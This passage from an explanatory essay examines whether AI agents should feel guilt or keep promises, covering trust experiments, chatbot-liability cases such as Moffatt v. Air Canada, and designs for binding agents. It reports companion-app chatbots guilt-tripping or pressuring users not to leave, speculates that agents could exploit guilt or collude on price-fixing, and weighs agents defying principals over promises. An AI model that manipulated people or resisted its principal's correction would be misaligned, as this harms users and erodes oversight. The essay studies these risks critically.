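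The evidence for the robot is thin because it comes from 23 students, 10 of whom heard a promise. The students also rated the robot after deciding whether to trust it, so some may have rated it as more human because they had trusted it. The actress had instructions to avoid facial expressions and wore the robot's hair and clothes, which may explain why the students trusted her least.

The robot's promise was no reason to trust it, because the researchers chose the sentence and the promise had no effect on what the robot decided. The decision depended on a number the researchers called the robot's mood, which its software adjusted according to how the student behaved in the room. The robot cooperated if its mood was positive, took if it was negative, and chose at random if it was neutral. If some students trusted the robot more because it had given its word, they were responding to a human-like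 voice and face with no commitment behind them.

This problem affects any agent whose messages and decisions come from separate processes, even if nobody intends to deceive. A company could train its agent to sound trustworthy, because customers like that, and separately train it to maximise profit. Making the agent more human-like would then increase people's trust without giving them any more reason for it. Cominelli and colleagues conclude that their results support efforts to make robots more human, but their robot shows why this could be harmful.

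Apologies can be just as misleading, as some models' were in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment. People may already be somewhat wary of what machines say. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues in which machine-generated promises were more frequent than human ones but less likely to be believed, so overall trust was about the same.

### Agents that use guilt on people

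A guilt-averse agent has to estimate what people expect of it. The same ability would help it work out what people think it expects of them, and which message would make them feel guiltiest about refusing. It could then use their guilt to get what it wants.

The agent's own guilt might not stop it from making a person feel guilty. If it talked her into handing over more money than she had planned to, she would end up with less than she had expected, so the agent would incur a penalty under the formula. But the formula counts only material payoffs, so the agent would incur no penalty for making her feel guilty without taking any money from her, however unpleasant she found it.

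Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, already make such appeals, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to pose as users on six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

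On five of the apps, 37% of replies used manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

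The researchers then tested five such replies on 1,161 American adults, who had each just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After saying goodbye, participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
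| A complaint that the user was leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

The two replies that most resemble guilt appeals kept people for the shortest time. De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and guilt didn't explain any of the effects. Curiosity explained much of why people stayed for the hint, and anger helped explain why they wrote back after the other replies.

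Nevertheless, 54% of the participants who wrote again after the chatbot's plea not to leave replied courteously, and some reassured it. They may have been following the ordinary manners of saying goodbye without feeling guilty, or they may have felt guilty but been reluctant to admit feeling that way about a program. The experiment also can't show how somebody would react to a companion they had talked to for a year. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually arises in close relationships.

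Guilt appeals may also drive users away, so a company that cared only about keeping them would do better to make them curious. In a further experiment, people who read the plea rated their intention to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint.

People who feel little guilt towards a machine can still be swayed when it appeals to their guilt about other people. A charity's fundraising agent, for example, might make someone feel guilty about the children who would go without help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers in raising money for Save the Children. The 2,888 participants could each donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 7 pence compared with a chat about something else,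 and talking to Claude raised it by 21 pence.

There is no direct evidence that guilt was responsible. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Afterwards they asked people about seven ways their partner might have influenced them, but guilt wasn't one of them. The closest were emotional arousal and the regret people expected to feel if they didn't give. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, though Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Facts about children in need could make people feel guilty without anyone trying to, so the experiment doesn't rule guilt out.

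One of Claude's largest leads was on commitment escalation, getting someone to agree to something small and then building on it. This suggests that an agent could exploit people's wish to keep their word as well as their guilt, although Claude had no instruction to do so. The effect on donations didn't last. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to Claude did not give significantly more.

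## Which expectations and promises should bind an agent

People can't choose what makes them feel guilty, but an AI agent's developer can decide which unmet expectations and broken promises carry a penalty. The developer can try to keep the kind of guilt that makes partners trust the agent without the kind that strangers exploit.

### Four designs and three tests

Consider four agents, each of which could be the trustee in the trust game:

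- **The maximiser** cares only about its own payoff.
- **The guilt-averse agent** has a guilt sensitivity (θ) of 2 and counts all of its partner's expectations.
- **The conditionally guilt-averse agent** also has a θ of 2, but counts only expectations that its own promise created. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed this motive to explain their experiment on promises.
- **The promise-keeper** loses a fixed 5 units (*c* = 5) whenever it breaks its word, whatever anyone expected.

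The first test is the trust game, with and without a promise. In the second, a stranger convinces the agent that he was counting on getting all 100 of its units, though it has promised him nothing. In the third, a stranger says he has found a parcel belonging to the agent's principal and will return it for 4 units. The agent promises to pay him that evening, then discovers that there is no parcel. It believes he is still counting on the money.

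| Test | Maximiser | Guilt-averse | Conditionally guilt-averse | Promise-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, no promise | Takes | Cooperates | Takes | Takes |
| Trust game, after a promise | Takes | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Stranger claims to expect 100 | Pays 0 | Pays 100 | Pays 0 | Pays 0 |
| Agent promised 4 because of a lie | Pays 0 | Pays 4 | Pays 4 | Pays 4 |

The trust game results assume that the truster's decision to trust has raised β to at least 0.5. Taking would then cause either guilt-averse agent at least 10 units of guilt, more than the 4 units it would gain. A truster who knew an agent's design would stay out in every case where the table shows the agent taking.

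Tying the motive to the agent's own promises therefore loses little in the trust game, since the agent can simply promise to cooperate. It also defeats the stranger who claims to expect 100. But he can still exploit the agent if he can get it to promise him something, and in the third test a lie is enough. Both promise-based agents pay even after they discover the lie, because nothing in their formulas makes a lie matter. (A lie that the agent never discovered could cheat the maximiser too.)

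The promise-keeper at least limits its losses. If it had promised 100 for a more valuable parcel, it would break its word, because that would save it 100 and cost it only 5. The conditionally guilt-averse agent would pay the 100. Making *c* proportional to the stakes would lead the promise-keeper to keep large honest promises too, but it would also remove the limit on its losses.

The common law ties some duties to promises in a similar way. Ederer and Stremitzer point out that the doctrine of promissory estoppel can protect someone who relied on another person to their own detriment, but only if that person's promise led them to do so.

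### Limits on guilt

The guilt-averse agent is the only one of the four that protects partners who never received a promise. A developer who wants to keep that advantage has to limit what the agent will do out of guilt.

One limit is to count only what a reasonable person in the partner's position would expect. If the customary tip is 5, a taxi driver who expected 100 still gets 5. But new kinds of trade between agents may have no customs, and an agent that judges for itself what is reasonable gains by setting a low standard. Partners whose expectations are unusual but sincere would learn not to trust it.

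Another option is to cap the penalty. Suppose the agent never loses more than 5 units to guilt. Taking in the trust game is then worth 14 − 5 = 9, so it still cooperates. The stranger who claims to expect 100 gets nothing, because paying him would cost 100 and spare the agent only 5 units of guilt. However, he could get almost 5 by claiming to expect just under 5, and then do the same under another name. The agent would also stop cooperating whenever taking gained it more than 5.

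A better cap would depend on what the partner gave up by relying on the agent. In the trust game, the truster gives up the 5 she would have got by staying out. If the agent counts at most 5 units of her disappointment, taking still causes it 10 units of guilt. This cap works at any scale, because what she risks grows with what the agent could gain by taking. A driver who would have made the trip anyway has given up nothing, so claiming to expect 100 gets him nothing. To exploit the agent, he would have to invent a loss, such as a better fare he turned down, which the agent may find easier to check than an expectation. However, the agent would never tip, and it would feel no guilt towards people who had no choice about dealing with it.

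The agent could also ignore any expectation for which it has no evidence from before the dispute, such as a dated message or the truster's decision to trust. This would rule out claims made up afterwards, but not the claim of a driver who really expects 100 because he knows the agent pays whatever drivers expect. Honest partners who kept no records would also lose their protection, so they would have less reason to deal with the agent.

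### Promises the agent should avoid making

An agent bound only by its own promises can protect itself by making fewer of them, but it then loses business with honest people. In the trust game, a promise to an honest truster raises the agent's payoff from 5 to 10. If the agent loses 4 on each promise to a liar, promising everyone is worthwhile as long as fewer than five in nine requests are fraudulent. If it loses 100, the limit is one in 21. The agent can therefore promise freely when it has little to lose, but should check the facts first when it could lose a lot.

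An agent can also word a promise so that a lie cancels it, for example by promising to pay only if the stranger has the parcel. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick says in *The Methods of Ethics* that such a promise doesn't bind if both sides understood it to depend on a statement that turns out to be false. An honest partner loses nothing by this as long as she can check the condition too. If only the agent can check it, the agent can use the condition as an excuse to break its word.

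The agent should refuse to promise anything wrong. Sidgwick argues that a promise to do something immoral can't bind, because otherwise people could escape any duty by promising not to fulfil it. A likely case for AI agents is collusion. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) warns that agents able to bargain with each other could strike deals that benefit the people they act for at everyone else's expense. An agent that felt bound by a price-fixing agreement would make the cartel more stable. Refusing such promises reduces only the kind of cooperation that harms other people.

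The exception has to be narrow, though, because promises can change what one ought to do. In Sidgwick's example, someone might have a duty to give his spare money to a deserving hospital, but not once he has promised all of it to an undeserving friend. If an agent could drop a promise whenever it found a better use for the money, people would have little reason to rely on its promises.

### Promises the principal never authorised

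An agent may also promise something that it has no authority to offer. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused the refund.

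Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, not breach of a promise. The claim required that the airline had been careless and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Damages for negligent misrepresentation are meant to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. But the tribunal awarded the difference between the full fare and the reduced one, so in effect the airline had to honour its chatbot's assurance.

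*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is a weak precedent. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Later cases have been decided both ways.

German courts have also held companies responsible for false statements by their AI systems. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two directors as specialist doctors. The clinic argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes another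 German case, in which a court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries even though Google warns users to double-check them. Google plans to appeal.

A Chinese court reached the opposite decision about an explicit promise. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that a chatbot invented a campus of a real university, insisted that it existed, and promised the user 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if this was false. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost.

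The court gave four reasons why the promise generated by the model didn't bind its developer, according to Song and Wu (2026) in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (roughly, "China's first lawsuit over a generative AI hallucination"). An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't act as anyone's agent or messenger. The developer hadn't used the model to express its own intentions. Neither custom nor common understanding gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. And the developer had never shown a willingness to be bound by what the model generated.

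These outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares, whereas the Chinese user was talking to a general-purpose chatbot whose developer had not suggested that it would pay for mistakes. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), by the American law firm McDermott, compares a company's chatbot to a vending machine. Whether the chatbot can bind the company depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to make deals.

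*The Bot Gave Away the Store* reaches a similar answer through the law of agency, which distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. A chatbot's actual authority comes from its instructions, and its apparent authority comes from what the company has led customers to believe the chatbot can do. By this standard, a company can't avoid responsibility for a chatbot's promises just by having privately told it not to make them.

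Requiring principals to compensate people who reasonably relied on their agent keeps the agent's promises valuable. It also gives principals a reason to control what their agents promise, although some may forbid promises altogether.

The developer should penalise the agent for *making* a promise that its principal hasn't authorised. A penalty for breaking promises wouldn't solve the problem of authority, because the principal holds the money and an agent that has promised too much often can't deliver. Tang and colleagues' program, which checks a model's promises against its tools, could also check those promises against a list of permissions.

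### When a promise stops binding

An exception for fraud would close the gap that the third test exposed, but it is hard to define. Sidgwick thinks most people would feel free to break a promise that they clearly wouldn't have made without the other person's false statement. He is less sure when the statement was only one reason among several, or when the other person hinted at something false or concealed a relevant fact. If the mistake was innocent, he thinks most people would still consider the promise binding unless it was explicitly conditional.

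A developer could run Sidgwick's main test on an AI agent in a way that isn't possible with a person, by giving fresh copies of the agent the same conversation with the false statement corrected and seeing whether they still make the promise. If most of them don't, the lie probably influenced the original promise. An honest partner loses nothing from an exception for promises obtained by lying, unless the agent mistakes an error for a lie.

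Promises made under duress raise a similar problem. Suppose a criminal locks the principal's files, and the agent promises to pay him after he unlocks them. According to the abstract of *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai, 2019), the dominant view is that such a promise gives the criminal no right to payment and the victim no new reason to pay. Seana Shiffrin agrees that the criminal gains no right to payment, but thinks the promise can still matter morally if the victim offered it and the criminal didn't dictate it.

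An exception for promises made under duress can hurt the victim. Schelling's kidnapper couldn't release his victim because he couldn't rely on her promise. Similarly, an agent that didn't consider itself bound by forced promises might never get back files that a criminal had locked. But criminals would have more reason to lock files if they knew that agents kept such promises. The exception is therefore probably worth having, even though it makes some individual cases worse.

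Letting the recipient release the agent from a promise does the least harm, because the decision is hers. The agent would have to confirm that the release came from her, since a rival could forge one, and that the principal hadn't pressured her into it. If the recipient is also an agent, it may not have the authority to give up something owed to its own principal.

Sometimes a promise no longer has a point and the recipient can't be reached. Suppose an agent has promised to deliver a cake to a party, and the host, who isn't answering messages, has cancelled the party. A promise-keeping agent would deliver the cake to an empty house, while a conditionally guilt-averse agent wouldn't if it thought the cake was now worth nothing to the host. Sidgwick says most people would try to do what the recipient would have wanted, but that this makes the duty vague, because her wishes in one situation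 are a poor guide to her wishes in another. An agent could keep trying to reach her and put off anything it couldn't undo. If it had to decide, it could cancel the cake and refund her.

### Conflicting duties

Suppose an agent has promised its last ticket to two buyers. The first expects to gain 6 from it and the second expects to gain 10. The conditionally guilt-averse agent gives it to the second, because disappointing him would cause 20 units of guilt, while disappointing the first would cause 12. Either buyer could therefore get the ticket by exaggerating how much it is worth to him. The promise-keeper loses 5 whichever promise it breaks, so it has no reason to prefer one buyer to the other.

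Sidgwick holds that a promise can't cancel an earlier obligation. This implies that if an agent promises the same ticket to two buyers, the first should get it, however much either buyer exaggerates their disappointment. The agent should also compensate the second buyer, who did nothing wrong. Checking a record of earlier promises before making a new one would prevent most such conflicts, but all copies of the agent would need to share the record, since two copies could promise the same ticket at the same moment.

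A principal might also order the agent to break a promise that the agent had the authority to make. The order doesn't cancel the promise, because only the recipient can do that. But an agent that defied its principal whenever it had made a promise would be hard to correct, and strangers could turn it against its principal by getting it to promise things. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to obey an order to stop, refuse to conceal that it has stopped, and tell the recipient at once so that she can limit her losses or make a claim against the principal.

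This compromise makes the agent's word less reliable. If principals intervene with probability *r*, trusting is worth 10(1 − *r*) to the truster, so she should still trust when *r* is below one half. But a selfish principal would always intervene in a one-off deal, because he gains 4 by taking. The agent's conscience is then useless unless something outside the agent restrains the principal, such as a contract that would cost him more than 4 if he intervened.

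### Whether the exceptions destroy trust

A promise is useful because it reassures the person who receives it, and an agent with many ways out of its promises may reassure her no more than a maximiser would. Sidgwick sees this danger in the view that promises bind only while circumstances stay much the same, which he says "very much impairs the theoretical definiteness of the duty". He ends by listing the conditions under which a promise clearly binds. He thinks that if any of them fails, thoughtful people no longer agree on whether the promise binds.

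But most of the exceptions needn't worry an honest truster, because they apply only if she lies, threatens someone, asks for something wrong or releases the agent. She does have to trust the agent to apply them correctly, which an auditor could test on copies of it.

Exceptions for changed circumstances, or for promises that have become too burdensome to keep, are more dangerous. They depend on the agent's situation, which the truster often can't see, and the agent gains 4 by finding an excuse. The experiment on incomplete promises suggests that people in this position convince themselves that the excuse is good.

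The agent could instead be required to compensate her for what she gave up by trusting it, which is 5 in the trust game. An agent that took 14 and paid her 5 would keep 9, less than the 10 it gets by cooperating, so it has no reason to invent an excuse. If cooperating unexpectedly became so expensive that it left the agent with only 2, the agent would break its word and pay her the 5, and she would be no worse off than if she had stayed out. For this to work, breaking its word without compensating her must reduce the agent's utility by more than 5 units, and the agent must have the money to pay.

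### Enforcement without a motive

Contracts, deposits and reputation systems need no conscience, but each of them depends on conditions that many deals between agents don't meet.

| Arrangement | What it needs | Where it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contract | An owner to sue and proof of what the agent did | Anonymous agents, hidden effort, sums too small to be worth a claim |
| Deposit | Money in advance and a neutral party that learns the result | Agents without funds, results that only one side can see |
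| Reputation | A lasting name and honest reports | New agents, disposable names, an agent's last deal before it disappears |

Even a successful legal claim can be slow. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply and a large airline to claim against, and still waited fifteen months for less than C$700. The Centre for Human Progress points out that punishing a cheat usually burdens the punisher, so people may leave it to others. Among AI agents, who bears that burden depends on how developers design them. Software could make claims almost free to file, including false ones.

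Where one of these arrangements works, it is usually better than relying on the agent's motives, because a stranger can't exploit the agent by claiming to be disappointed. Fraud and duress are still dangers, but contract law has long had rules for them. Where none of the arrangements works, as between strangers who can't identify each other, a motive is less useful than it might seem, because the truster can't tell whether the agent has it. An auditor could certify the agent, but if the truster can confirm that she is dealing with the certified agent, she can probably also find its owner or report on its conduct.

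Guilt aversion and promise-keeping are most useful as motives when a principal can identify the agent but can't observe its effort, as with a contractor. She could use a contract for the parts of the work she can check, such as the delivery date, and rely on the agent's promise to work hard on the rest.
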